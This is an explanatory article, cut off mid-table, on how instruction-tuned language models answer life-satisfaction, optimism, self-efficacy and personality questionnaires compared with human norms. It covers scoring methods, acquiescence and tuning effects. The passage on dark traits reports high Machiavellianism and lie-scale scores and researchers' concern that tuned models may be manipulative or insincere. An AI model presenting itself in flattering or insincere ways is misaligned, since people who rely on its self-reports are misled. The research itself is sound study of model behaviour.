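# Optimism bias in instruction-tuned language models on well-being and self-report questionnaires

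## Self-report questionnaires and how a language model answers them

Psychologists measure how satisfied, hopeful or anxious people are largely by asking them. Researchers have given the same questionnaires to large language models, and models trained to act as assistants have often given more favourable answers than people do. The Satisfaction With Life Scale, for example, contains statements such as "I am satisfied with my life" and has a maximum score of 35. People in economically developed countries average somewhere between 20 and 24. *Evaluating Psychological Safety of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022), later extended to newer models, reports an average of 27 for the June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4.

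GPT-4 has no job, health or family to be satisfied with, so a pleasant life cannot explain its total score on a questionnaire. Possible explanations include the model's training, the wording of the scale, the prompt, and the way researchers convert the model's text into a number.

### How a self-report scale works

A self-report scale is a questionnaire in which respondents rate statements about themselves, and the researcher combines the ratings into a score. The Satisfaction With Life Scale has five statements, including "In most ways my life is close to my ideal" and "The conditions of my life are excellent". Each is rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so totals range from 5 to 35, and choosing the middle option every time gives 20. The verbal labels for ranges of totals are conventions, and the cutoffs differ between sources. The "extremely satisfied" band starts at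 31 in the questionnaire repository Medical Data Models, while Li and colleagues start their top band at 30.

The Flourishing Scale works the same way, with eight statements about purpose, relationships, competence and similar topics, such as "I lead a purposeful and meaningful life", "People respect me" and "I am optimistic about my future". Totals run from 8 to 56, and 32 is neutral. In *New Well-Being Measures*, Diener, Wirtz and colleagues (2010) tested the scale on 689 college students.

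Several other scales recur in research on language models:

- The revised Life Orientation Test (LOT-R) measures optimism with ten statements, four of which are fillers that do not count.
- The General Self-Efficacy scale measures confidence in one's ability to cope, with ten statements and totals from 10 to 40.
- Big Five questionnaires measure extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and low mood), usually as an average from 1 to 5 for each trait.
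- The PHQ-9 asks how often nine symptoms of depression have occurred in the past two weeks, with totals from 0 to 27.
- The GAD-7 does the same for seven symptoms of anxiety, with totals from 0 to 21.

Low scores are favourable on the PHQ-9, the GAD-7 and neuroticism scales. A *positive shift* is a difference towards the favourable end of a scale, whether that end is high or low, relative to a human average, another model, or the same model under another prompt.

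Studies can score the same scale differently. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Who is ChatGPT?*, used ratings of 0 to 4 for the LOT-R's six scored statements, so totals could range from 0 to 24. The brain-imaging study *Neurostructural correlates of optimism* used ratings of 1 to 5, so totals could range from 6 to 30. A total of 18 is the midpoint of the 6-to-30 range but well above the midpoint of the 0-to-24 range.

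### Human norms

A raw total means little without a human norm, which is the average and spread of a scale's scores in a stated sample of people. The Flourishing Scale has norms from Diener and colleagues' student sample and from a much larger sample of New Zealand adults, whose figures the test provider NovoPsych reports. Huang and colleagues took their norms from earlier studies of people, as did Li and colleagues.

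| Scale | Sample | Mean | Standard deviation | Midpoint of scale | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing Scale | 689 college students | 44.97 | 6.56 | 32 | Diener and colleagues |
| Flourishing Scale | 9,646 adults, New Zealand | 43.82 | 8.36 | 32 | NovoPsych |
| LOT-R (0 to 24) | 1,288 people, United Kingdom | 14.7 | 4.0 | 12 | Huang and colleagues |
| General Self-Efficacy | 19,120 people, 25 countries or regions | 29.6 | 5.3 | 25 | Huang and colleagues |
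| Big Five: neuroticism | 1,221 young people, China | 3.3 | 0.8 | 3 | Huang and colleagues |
| Big Five: neuroticism | 3,387,303 people, United States | 2.90 | 0.82 | 3 | Li and colleagues |

People tend to score towards the favourable end of the well-being and confidence scales. In the student sample, a neutral Flourishing total of 32 falls at the 5th percentile. A model that answered "neither agree nor disagree" to every item would therefore look very unhappy compared with students. A model can also score well above neutral without answering more favourably than people do.

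The standard deviation measures how widely individuals scatter around the average, and it makes different scales comparable:

difference in human standard deviations = (score − human mean) ÷ human standard deviation

A Flourishing total of 52 is 1.07 standard deviations above the student mean ((52 − 44.97) ÷ 6.56) and 0.98 above the New Zealand adult mean. The choice of sample makes little difference here but a good deal for neuroticism, where a model that averages 2.9 matches the American norm exactly and is half a standard deviation more favourable than the Chinese one.

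The difference between a model's score and the human average has to be divided by the standard deviation among people. Papers on language models also report standard deviations for the models, but these usually measure how much one model's score varied over repeated runs (ten per scale in Huang and colleagues' study). Some models' scores barely vary between runs, so dividing by their standard deviation would make a trivial difference look enormous.

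Applying human norms to a model also assumes that the scale measures the same thing in people and models. Among people, the Satisfaction With Life Scale has good internal consistency, ranging from .79 to .89, where values near 1 mean that answers to its statements rise and fall together. This doesn't guarantee that the scale works the same way for language models. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the differences between models in questionnaire scores. The dimension spanned scales for personality, empathy and emotion, and a model's position on it reflected partly how readily the model claimed inner experiences and partly how socially desirable its answers were. Two models with different life satisfaction scores may therefore differ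 mainly in how they tend to answer questionnaires in general.

### Base models and tuned models

A base model is a language model trained only to predict what comes next in a very large amount of text. If a researcher types a questionnaire statement followed by "Answer:", the base model continues the document with something plausible, which may be a rating, a second statement, or the first statement again. The continuation could belong to any writer whose text might have begun that way, so the answers have no fixed respondent. Much of the early work uses GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, as the base model.

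Instruction tuning is further training on example requests paired with good answers. It turns a program that continues documents into one that does what the user asks, answering consistently as a helpful assistant. When a questionnaire asks about "my life", the tuned model has therefore already learned a way of speaking in the first person. Li and colleagues describe InstructGPT as GPT-3 after this kind of training.

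The models behind most chat products also go through reward training. Usually, people compare alternative answers to the same request, and a separate model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developer then trains the language model to favor answers that this preference model scores highly. An AI system can supply the preferences instead of people. The score applies to the whole answer, including its tone, and the procedure does not check whether the model's statements about itself are accurate.

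A tuned model is one that has had instruction tuning, reward training or both. Outsiders often cannot tell which stage produced a change in a commercial model. They can examine open-weight models more closely, because anyone can download the parameters. Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, tested 206 open-weight models: 82 base models, 101 finished assistants and 23 versions from intermediate stages of tuning.

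### Two ways of reading an answer

The obvious way to score a model is to let it write and then look for a rating in the text. This mostly works with tuned models, although many tend to decline questions about their own feelings or opinions. To get around this, Huang and colleagues told models that they could only reply with numbers, and Li and colleagues began their prompts to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by telling the models that they were taking a test and had to answer. The resulting scores show what a model picks when the prompt does not allow it to decline.

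Scoring free text also requires rules for ambiguous answers. Li and colleagues' scoring program counted an answer as "Agree" if it merely repeated the statement. That guess is reasonable for a person but doubtful for a base model, which may repeat a sentence because repetition is a likely continuation of the text.

The other way is to read the probabilities that the model gives to the answer options instead of using a written answer. Suppose a model gives probability 0.1 to a rating of 4, 0.5 to a rating of 5 and 0.4 to a rating of 6. The researcher can record the most likely option, 5, or the probability-weighted average, 5.3. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that this method became standard for models like GPT-3 because they follow instructions so poorly that their written completions are hard to interpret, while researchers can always rank the options by probability.

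For tuned models, the two readings can often disagree. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, put 414 opinion-survey questions to six tuned models. They compared the option with the highest probability as the first word of the reply with the option the model chose in its written answer. The two differed 66.2% of the time in the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.3% of the time in the largest. One reason is that an assistant may begin with "Sure" or with a refusal, so the probabilities for A, B and C at that position are a poor guide to the answer that follows. The prompt can also distort the probabilities. After an example that ended in "Answer: C", the first-word reading picked C about 85% of the time in the largest Llama 2 model, while the written answers were more evenly spread.

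A larger comparison, *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025), points the same way. It simulated 32 million answers to political surveys, using eight methods of extracting a choice. On the 2017 German election survey, agreement with real voters was 0.24 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the model had to choose a valid option in a fixed format than when its choice was read from first-word probabilities. The models were answering as described voters, so the figure does not carry over to self-description, but the effect is large enough to justify checking how answers were read before comparing two studies. The risk of a misleading comparison is greatest when a study reads a base model's answers from probabilities and its chat version's answers from text, because a difference between them could then come from either the reading method or the training.

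### Agreeing with everything and looking good

Acquiescence means agreeing with statements regardless of their content. A respondent who fully agrees with both "Is talkative" and "Tends to be quiet" is acquiescing. Scale builders guard against this with reverse-keyed items, which are worded so that agreement lowers the score. "Tends to be quiet" is one such item on the extraversion scale of the Big Five Inventory. To score a reverse-keyed item rated from 1 to 5, the scorer subtracts the rating from 6, so a 5 becomes a 1.

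Reverse-keyed items lower the score a respondent can get by agreeing with everything. The inventory's extraversion scale has five ordinary items and three reverse-keyed ones, so a respondent who gives every statement a 5 scores (5 × 5 + 3 × 1) ÷ 8 = 3.5. The LOT-R balances three hopeful statements against three gloomy ones, such as "If something can go wrong for me, it will", so total agreement produces 12 out of 24, the midpoint. The Satisfaction With Life Scale, the Flourishing Scale and the General Self-Efficacy scale have no reverse-keyed items, so total agreement produces the most favourable scores possible, 35, 56 and 40 respectively. A model's high score on any of these three could therefore reflect only a tendency to agree. On the PHQ-9 and GAD-7, a habit of choosing the top option would instead make the model look ill.

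Social desirability bias is the tendency to answer in ways that make the respondent look good. An older personality questionnaire that Huang and colleagues used includes 21 questions meant to detect it, such as "Are all your habits good and desirable ones?" Few people can honestly say yes. Adults scored about 7 on this set, while GPT-4 scored 18. It is debatable whether GPT-4's score reflects the same bias, because the questions rely on the respondent having committed everyday lapses, which a program has had no opportunity to do.

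Reverse-keyed items help to distinguish acquiescence from socially desirable responding. Both lead a respondent to agree with "Is a reliable worker", but an acquiescent respondent also agrees with "Tends to be lazy", while one trying to look good disagrees. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) found that reversing every item in a Big Five questionnaire reduced the models' favourable slant but did not remove it, so acquiescence was at most part of the cause.

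### Two meanings of "optimism bias"

In psychology, optimism bias usually means an error of prediction. *Neither an Optimist Nor a Pessimist Be* defines it as overestimating the likelihood of positive events and underestimating that of negative ones, and reports that about 80% of people show it. *Optimism, Agency, and Success* gives the example of a driver who underestimates the chance of ever having a car accident. When applied to language models, the term can also mean a favourable slant in their answers about themselves.

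A high score on a self-report questionnaire does not necessarily indicate optimism bias. Agreeing with "I am satisfied with my life" makes no prediction about the future. The LOT-R comes closer because its items concern what respondents expect. But it measures only a general expectation that things will go well and does not compare that expectation with what happens, so someone with good prospects can score high without overestimating them.

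In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) gave 16 models 60 short scenarios about other people and projects, and asked them to forecast the chance of success and, separately, the chance of failure. Consistent answers add up to 100. Their measure, Skew, is the success estimate minus (100 minus the failure estimate), and they count a positive value as optimism. Fourteen models had a positive Skew.

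The formula supports that label only weakly. It reduces to the sum of the two estimates minus 100, so it treats success and failure alike. For example, estimates of 70 for success and 50 for failure give +20, and so do 50 for success and 70 for failure. Cho and Koshiyama's opening example, a start-up with a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, scores −15, which their convention classes as pessimistic. One would expect a positive Skew from a model that overrates whichever outcome the question names, and that looks more like acquiescence than optimism. Cho and Koshiyama also report the average success and failure estimates separately, and only that breakdown can show whether a model is optimistic or pessimistic.

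### Three comparisons

Claims that a tuned model is "too positive" rest on three different comparisons, and a result from one does not settle the others.

Comparing a tuned model's answers with human norms shows whether they would be unusual for a person, but not where they came from. The base model might already have answered that way because it learned from text in which people present themselves favorably.

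Comparing a tuned model with its base version isolates the effect of tuning, provided that the tuned model was made from that base. Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues compared 67 such pairs, and in 62 of them scores for warm, meaningful self-description rose after tuning. GPT-3 and GPT-4 are not such a pair, because GPT-4 was a new model rather than GPT-3 with more tuning. Matched pairs can also be hard to compare in practice, because base models often fail to produce a usable answer. In Cho and Koshiyama's forecasting study, only about 11% of one Mistral base model's replies contained a readable number, compared with all of the replies from its chat version.

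Comparing a model with another model and comparing it with humans can give opposite results. Li and colleagues found that InstructGPT's life satisfaction total was about 19, nearly double GPT-3's but still below the human average.

Giving the same model different prompts shows how much its answers depend on the situation, because its training stays the same. Salecha and colleagues varied how many questions GPT-4 saw at once. Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues had models answer as themselves and as a typical human. In the quarter of their 41 assistants least likely to claim distress, loss of control and similar failings, average agreement with statements of distress, on a scale from 0 to 1, was .19 when the models answered as themselves and .47 when they answered as a typical human.

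## Life satisfaction and flourishing scores across the GPT series

Li and colleagues gave the Satisfaction With Life Scale and the Flourishing Scale to a series of OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and the scores rose at every step. They first posted the study in 2022. An earlier version, titled *Does GPT-3 Demonstrate Psychopathy?*, and the 2024 version cover different models, so they differ in how much they can show about tuning. All of the models date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores may not describe current ones.

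### How the models took the tests

The earlier version used the well-being scales to compare OpenAI's base GPT-3 model (davinci) with two tuned models of the InstructGPT type, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002. The 2024 version kept davinci but used a later InstructGPT model, text-davinci-003, and added the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Li and colleagues also gave personality tests to models from other developers, including Google's FLAN-T5-XXL in the earlier version and Meta's Llama-2-chat-7B in the 2024 version.

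Each prompt contained a single statement and took the form "Do you [answer options] with the following statement? Why? [statement] Answer:". The model wrote its reply at a temperature of 0.7, which leaves some randomness in the choice of words.

Language models can favour an option because of its place in the list. To cancel this out, Li and colleagues put the options in every possible order and took three replies for each order. The score for a statement is the average over all of these replies:

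statement score = sum of the ratings ÷ (3 × n!)

Here n is the number of options and n! is the number of ways to order them. Both well-being scales have seven options, which gives 5,040 orders and 15,120 replies per statement. The scale total is the sum of the statement scores.

A rule-based program converted each reply into a rating, with extra rules for replies that named no option.

Because the scores are averaged over orders in which each option comes first equally often, a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 4 out of 7 on every statement. A model that picked at random would also average 4. A total far from neutral therefore has to come from something other than the order of the options. Order still changed some individual answers. For example, text-davinci-002 slightly disagreed with "I hate being the center of attention" under one order and agreed with it under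 another. Li and colleagues found conflicts like this in about 5% of answers.

### The scores

These are the well-being results from the 2024 version, with the average rating per statement worked out from the totals:

| Model | Flourishing (8 to 56) | Per statement | Life satisfaction (5 to 35) | Per statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 21.32 | 2.67 | 9.97 | 1.99 |
| InstructGPT | 36.52 | 4.57 | 19.23 | 3.85 |
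| GPT-3.5 | 43.41 | 5.43 | 23.27 | 4.65 |
| GPT-4 | 51.66 | 6.46 | 27.02 | 5.40 |
| Neutral on every statement | 32 | 4 | 20 | 4 |

GPT-3 answered well below neutral on both the life satisfaction and flourishing scales. Its average life satisfaction rating was almost exactly "disagree". InstructGPT was slightly above neutral on flourishing and slightly below it on life satisfaction. GPT-4's average flourishing rating was about halfway between "agree" and "strongly agree".

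Two of the life satisfaction figures are uncertain. The text of the 2024 version gives GPT-4's total as 29.71, while its table gives 27.02. The GPT-3.5 figure, 23.27, is the same as the one the earlier version reports for text-davinci-002, a different model. That could be a coincidence, but differences of two or three points in this column don't support strong conclusions.

GPT-3's low totals are hard to explain. The order of the options can't account for them, and scoring repeated statements as "Agree" would have raised them. A general habit of disagreeing also seems unlikely, because GPT-3 averaged 3.13 out of 5, slightly above the midpoint, on nine statements about manipulating people, none of them reverse-keyed. But that test had five options and no "strongly disagree", so the low well-being totals could come from the seven-option format as well as from the content of the statements.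 A total of 9.97 is also not good evidence of an unhappy respondent, because a base model's answers don't come from one fixed respondent.

### Comparison with people

Li and colleagues compared the models with human averages on the personality tests, but for the well-being tests they relied on verbal bands such as "highly satisfied", which can mislead. In the earlier version of their paper, they put text-davinci-002 in the highly satisfied band for a flourishing total of 48.41, which is only about half a standard deviation above the average of the college students in the scale's original validation study.

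Published samples allow a better comparison. For flourishing, these include the student and New Zealand norms and two smaller studies that show how much averages vary. *Psychometric properties of the Spanish version of the Flourishing Scale* reports a mean of 46.65 in Honduras, and *Psychometric evaluation of the Russian version of the flourishing scale* reports 40.9 among older adults in Siberia.

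The best single source for life satisfaction is a Dutch panel drawn at random from the population register. *Do Cross-Group Differences in Life Satisfaction Reflect Measurement Bias or True Differences* (Joshanloo, 2022) analysed answers from 5,369 of its members in 2021. They averaged about 5.04 per statement, or 25.2 in total, slightly above the 20 to 24 usually given for economically developed countries. Young adults can score much lower, as in the two samples in *Childhood Centeredness is a Broader Predictor of Young Adulthood Mental Health*, which averaged 19.1 and 20.8.

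The next table shows how far each model's total lies from each human average, in human standard deviations. It uses 27.02 as GPT-4's life satisfaction total.

| Human sample | Mean (standard deviation) | GPT-3 | InstructGPT | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing: New Zealand adults | 43.82 (8.36) | −2.69 | −0.87 | −0.05 | +0.94 |
| Flourishing: college students | 44.97 (6.56) | −3.61 | −1.29 | −0.24 | +1.02 |
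| Flourishing: Honduras | 46.65 (8.05) | −3.15 | −1.26 | −0.40 | +0.62 |
| Flourishing: older adults, Siberia | 40.9 (7.1) | −2.76 | −0.62 | +0.35 | +1.52 |
| Life satisfaction: Dutch panel | 25.2 (5.7) | −2.67 | −1.05 | −0.34 | +0.32 |
| Life satisfaction: young adults, sample 1 | 19.1 (8.2) | −1.11 | +0.02 | +0.51 | +0.97 |
| Life satisfaction: young adults, sample 2 | 20.8 (7.8) | −1.39 | −0.20 | +0.32 | +0.80 |

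GPT-4 is the only model that scored above every human sample. GPT-3.5 scored close to the human averages, and InstructGPT scored mostly below them. On both scales, about three quarters of the rise from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had already happened by GPT-3.5, so most of the increase took scores from far below the human averages to roughly the same level.

The size of that shift depends on the human sample used for comparison, especially for life satisfaction. GPT-4 scored about a third of a standard deviation above the Dutch panel and nearly one standard deviation above the first group of young adults. InstructGPT's score was low compared with the Dutch panel's but about average for those young adults.

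No single human norm is enough for comparison, because life satisfaction varies widely between national groups. For *Life satisfaction around the world* (2025), Swami, Stieger and colleagues collected answers to the Satisfaction With Life Scale from 56,968 people in 65 nations. After adjusting for differences in how national groups use the scale, they estimated that the highest-scoring group, French-speaking Canadians, was about 1.6 standard deviations above the lowest, Ukrainians. That gap is larger than the one between GPT-4 and any of the life satisfaction samples in the table. The participants were volunteers, so the national figures are rough, and the survey ran during the COVID-19 pandemic.

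Both scales also leave limited room above the human average. The highest possible flourishing total, 56, is only 1.46 standard deviations above the New Zealand mean, while the lowest, 8, is 4.28 below it. A model can therefore score much further below the human average on this scale than above it. GPT-4's score was almost two thirds of the way from the New Zealand average to the maximum.

### Whether tuning caused the rise

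In the earlier version, Li and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning on more data consistently raised the well-being scores. This conclusion depends on the models differing mainly in their tuning. OpenAI had described InstructGPT as a tuned version of GPT-3, and Li and colleagues inferred from this that the models shared the same pretraining data. They could not check this because OpenAI did not release the data.

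OpenAI's list of its models, partly reproduced in the Microsoft support answer *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?*, contradicts the inference for some of them. According to the list, text-davinci-002 came from a different base model, code-davinci-002, from a series trained on text and code from before the last quarter of 2021, and text-davinci-003 is an improvement on text-davinci-002. So the InstructGPT model in the 2024 table was not simply GPT-3 with tuning added, and some of the 15-point difference in flourishing between the two could come from the newer base model.

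The later steps are even harder to interpret because the base model, the tuning and the prompt wording all change across them. GPT-4 was a new model, and only the prompts for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 began with the instruction about taking a test.

The best evidence for an effect of tuning is in the earlier version, because text-davinci-001 belonged to the original GPT-3 series. Its scores were already much higher than those of davinci:

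| Model in the earlier version | Flourishing | Life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| davinci (GPT-3) | 21.32 | 9.97 |
| text-davinci-001 | 37.88 | 18.47 |
| text-davinci-002 | 48.41 | 23.27 |

The first step raised the flourishing score by 16.56 points, about two standard deviations among New Zealand adults. This comparison covers only one pair of models, and nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that the two shared exactly the same starting point. Still, they are the closest available pair, and a difference this large makes it likely that tuning contributed a good deal to the early rise. But text-davinci-001 still scored below the human averages for flourishing, so the comparison cannot show that tuning made a model more positive than people.

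OpenAI withdrew davinci and all three text-davinci models on January 4, 2024, and offered newer models as replacements, so the original test can no longer be repeated through its service. Researchers can run a cleaner test by comparing matched base and chat versions of open-weight models, or by training a single model and measuring it before and after, as Li and colleagues did in a separate preference-tuning experiment on Llama 2.

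### Personality and the dark traits

The personality tests help check whether the tuned models simply agreed more, which alone would have raised both well-being totals. Li and colleagues used the Big Five Inventory, which has 44 statements, and the Short Dark Triad, which has 27 and measures Machiavellianism (a manipulative attitude), narcissism (excessive self-love) and psychopathy (a lack of empathy). Both use a 1-to-5 response scale, and most of their trait scales contain reverse-keyed items, for which agreement lowers the score.

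The table gives the results from the earlier version. The last column is the score a respondent would get by fully agreeing with every statement, calculated from the number of reverse-keyed items in each scale.

| Trait | GPT-3 | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | FLAN-T5-XXL | Human mean (standard deviation) | Agreeing with everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 3.06 | 3.34 | 3.42 | 3.49 | 3.39 (0.84) | 3.50 |
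| Agreeableness | 3.30 | 3.91 | 4.14 | 3.74 | 3.78 (0.67) | 3.22 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.19 | 3.62 | 3.84 | 3.46 | 3.59 (0.71) | 3.22 |
| Neuroticism | 2.93 | 2.73 | 2.64 | 2.78 | 2.90 (0.82) | 3.50 |
| Openness | 3.23 | 3.97 | 4.39 | 4.12 | 3.67 (0.66) | 4.20 |
| Machiavellianism | 3.13 | 3.49 | 3.60 | 3.93 | 2.96 (0.65) | 5.00 |
| Narcissism | 3.02 | 3.51 | 3.43 | 3.36 | 2.97 (0.61) | 3.67 |
| Psychopathy | 2.93 | 2.48 | 2.39 | 3.10 | 2.09 (0.63) | 4.11 |

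On the Big Five, both InstructGPT models scored more favourably than GPT-3, with higher agreeableness and conscientiousness and lower neuroticism. Acquiescence cannot explain this, because agreeing with everything would give an agreeableness score of 3.22, far below text-davinci-002's 4.14, and would raise neuroticism instead of lowering it. To get these scores, the models had to agree with flattering statements and disagree with at least some unflattering ones.

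Relative to human scores, the shift was modest on most traits. Text-davinci-002 scored about half a standard deviation above the American average on agreeableness and about a third of a standard deviation below it on neuroticism. The exception was openness, on which it scored 1.09 standard deviations above the average.

Of the three dark traits, psychopathy fell with tuning but stayed above the human average, while Machiavellianism and narcissism rose. A simple positivity bias doesn't explain this, because it should have lowered all three scores. On Machiavellianism, text-davinci-002 scored almost a full standard deviation above people. The tuned GPT models in the 2024 version showed the same pattern relative to GPT-3. FLAN-T5-XXL, which has a different base model, scored above GPT-3 on all three traits.

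Li and colleagues took this as a warning. They argued that the Big Five Inventory may miss darker tendencies because it describes people in mostly positive language, and that a model that avoids openly harmful text might still be manipulative or insincere. They also noted that GPT-3 scored lowest on well-being and high on psychopathy, and that low well-being and high psychopathy are correlated in people too. With so few models, this pattern is weak evidence of a humanlike personality.

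A less worrying explanation is the wording of the statements. Several of the narcissism statements are flattering, such as "People see me as a natural leader". A model that agrees with "People respect me" on the Flourishing Scale might well agree with that too, so one tendency to describe itself favorably could raise both scores. The psychopathy statements are often openly hostile ("Payback needs to be quick and nasty"), so an assistant that has learned to avoid hostile language would be likely to reject them.

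Machiavellianism scores are harder to explain because the trait's nine statements vary in tone. Some sound like cautious advice, such as "It's not wise to tell your secrets", while others are plainly unflattering, such as "I like to use clever manipulation to get my way". None is reverse-keyed, so a tendency to agree with any statement would also raise the score. Scores for the individual statements could show whether a model endorses manipulation or discretion, which the trait average cannot.

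The content of the statements also seems to affect the scores. GPT-4 averaged 6.46 per statement on flourishing and 5.40 on life satisfaction, although both scales use the same seven options. A model that agreed equally with everything would have the same average on both. The gap is possibly because an assistant can apply some of the flourishing statements to its work, such as "I actively contribute to the happiness and well-being of others". It is less clear what an assistant could mean by agreeing with "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing". People also tend to rate the flourishing statements higher, but the difference is smaller, with a New Zealand average of 5.48 for flourishing and a Dutch average of 5.04 for life satisfaction.

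### Newer models

A limited search in December 2026 found no study that had given these two scales to models released in 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether scores kept rising after GPT-4, levelled off or fell.

The closest later work, *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), adapted a different questionnaire, the 42-item Ryff scale, which covers six aspects of well-being, including autonomy, purpose in life and self-acceptance. It reworded items about colleagues, social life and bodily emotions to make more sense for a language model, whereas Li and colleagues had used the original human wording. The adapted items may suit a model better, but the changes make human norms for the Ryff scale harder to apply. The scores are also not comparable with totals on the two older scales.

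In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026), six newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, predicted how survey respondents would rate their life satisfaction from 1 to 10. These predictions reflect how the models see people and are not self-reports.

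## Optimism and self-confidence scales given to chat models

In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested chat models with PsychoBench, their collection of thirteen psychological scales, which includes the LOT-R for optimism and the General Self-Efficacy scale for self-confidence. Most of the models scored far higher than people on self-confidence, but the models' optimism scores varied widely. In a 2025 study, newer models scored lower than people on self-confidence.

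### How PsychoBench works

Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Meta's Llama 2. All five are tuned, so the results show how tuned models compare with human norms but not what tuning changed.

In each prompt, Huang and colleagues told the model that it was a helpful assistant who could only reply with numbers, explained the rating scale, and listed all the statements in random order. Seeing a whole scale at once may help a model recognise a psychological test, which can change its answers. They ran every scale ten times and averaged the totals. They set the temperature to zero, or almost zero for Llama 2, so most of the variation between runs probably comes from the order of the statements.

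To check whether the prompt mattered, they also gave GPT-3.5 a Big Five questionnaire under five other prompts, without the "helpful assistant" instruction, and at a higher temperature. Its neuroticism score stayed between 2.04 and 2.29 throughout. They did not repeat these checks with the optimism or self-efficacy scales.

### Optimism and self-confidence compared with people

The distances in this table are in human standard deviations. The last row gives the totals for a respondent who fully agrees with every statement.

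| Respondent | Optimism (0 to 24) | Distance from people | Self-efficacy (10 to 40) | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12.7 | −0.50 | 39.1 | +1.79 |
| Llama 2 13B | 19.9 | +1.30 | 30.4 | +0.15 |
| text-davinci-003 | 24.0 | +2.33 | 37.5 | +1.49 |
| GPT-3.5 | 18.0 | +0.83 | 38.5 | +1.68 |
| GPT-4 | 16.2 | +0.38 | 39.9 | +1.94 |
| People | 14.7 | 0 | 29.6 | 0 |
| Agreeing with everything | 12 | −0.68 | 40 | +1.96 |

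GPT-4 scored almost two standard deviations above people in self-confidence but only slightly above them in optimism. It could have scored much higher in optimism, since the scale's maximum is 2.33 standard deviations above the human average.

An average of 39.9 over ten runs means that 99 of GPT-4's 100 ratings were the highest possible, including at least nine of the ten for a statement about being able to get its way against opposition. A more likely explanation than acquiescence is that several of the self-efficacy statements are about solving problems, which is an assistant's job, while the LOT-R is about how one's own life will go. Acquiescence would produce the same result, because the self-efficacy scale has no reverse-keyed items, but GPT-4 did not agree with everything on the Big Five Inventory. It averaged 4.8 there for agreeableness, where total agreement gives 3.22.

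The smaller Llama 2 model looks like a clearer case of acquiescence, with totals close to those for agreeing with everything. But a respondent who always agreed would score 12 on the LOT-R every time, while this model's totals had a standard deviation of 3.7 across runs, nearly as large as the spread among people. Its optimism score therefore depended heavily on the order of the statements.

Text-davinci-003 had the maximum optimism score in all ten runs. Acquiescence cannot explain this, because half of the scored statements are gloomy.

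Optimism fell from text-davinci-003 to GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, while self-efficacy rose. Li and colleagues found that life satisfaction also rose across these three models. The two studies used different prompts, and perhaps different versions of the later models. Even so, a general tendency to answer more positively with each release would not explain the drop in optimism.

### Two neuroticism scores that disagree

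PsychoBench measures neuroticism with two questionnaires. The Big Five Inventory has eight statements on the trait, rated from 1 to 5, and the revised Eysenck Personality Questionnaire has 24 yes-or-no questions on it. The Eysenck questionnaire also has a lie scale, 21 questions meant to detect social desirability bias.

| Respondent | Neuroticism, Big Five (1 to 5) | Neuroticism, Eysenck (0 to 24) | Lie scale (0 to 21) |
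|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.7 | 6.5 | 13.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.9 | 13.1 | 14.0 |
| text-davinci-003 | 1.5 | 16.4 | 17.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.3 | 21.8 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 18.0 |
| People | 3.3 | 10.5 (men), 12.5 (women) | 7.1 (men), 6.9 (women) |

GPT-3.5's neuroticism score is 1.25 standard deviations below the human average on the Big Five Inventory, but on the Eysenck questionnaire it is 1.95 standard deviations above the average for men and 1.82 above the average for women. Text-davinci-003 has the lowest neuroticism score of the five models on one of these tests and the second highest on the other.

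The way the items are scored suggests acquiescence as a cause. In the standard Eysenck key, "yes" earns a point on all 24 neuroticism questions, so a respondent who always says yes scores 24. GPT-3.5's total means it said yes about 91% of the time. In the Big Five Inventory, three of the eight neuroticism items are reverse-keyed, so a respondent who fully agrees with every item scores only 3.5.

But acquiescence does not fit the rest of GPT-3.5's answers. Its Big Five neuroticism score of 2.3 is well below 3.5, so it must have disagreed with some of the anxious statements. It could still have been acquiescent only in the yes-or-no format, but it also scored only 5.0, slightly below people, on the Eysenck questionnaire's 32 questions about psychoticism, a trait that includes aggression and lack of empathy. These questions are keyed in both directions, so a low total requires a mixture of yes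 and no answers.

A tendency to say yes can therefore explain the high neuroticism total only if it affected some kinds of question and not others. The answers to individual questions could show whether it did, or whether the total has a simpler cause, such as a scoring error. This is harder to settle because the model answered only with numbers and gave no reasons.

Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2024), in *Personality testing of large language models*, got a different result with a third questionnaire, the newer BFI-2. They gave it to seven models and told them to pretend to be human. GPT-3.5 scored 2.96 on negative emotionality, the inventory's name for neuroticism, close to the human average of 3.07. Its answers agreed closely when they repeated the test five days later, so the score was not specific to one session. Because the three questionnaires gave different results, they are a poor basis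 for calling GPT-3.5 either calm or anxious.

### Answering as an ordinary person

Huang and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 several roles, including an ordinary person and a hero, and repeated the tests. They describe the ordinary-person scores as close to human averages. This is true of some scales but not others:

| Scale | Default assistant | Ordinary person | Hero | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
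| Self-efficacy | 38.5 | 29.6 | 39.8 | 29.6 |
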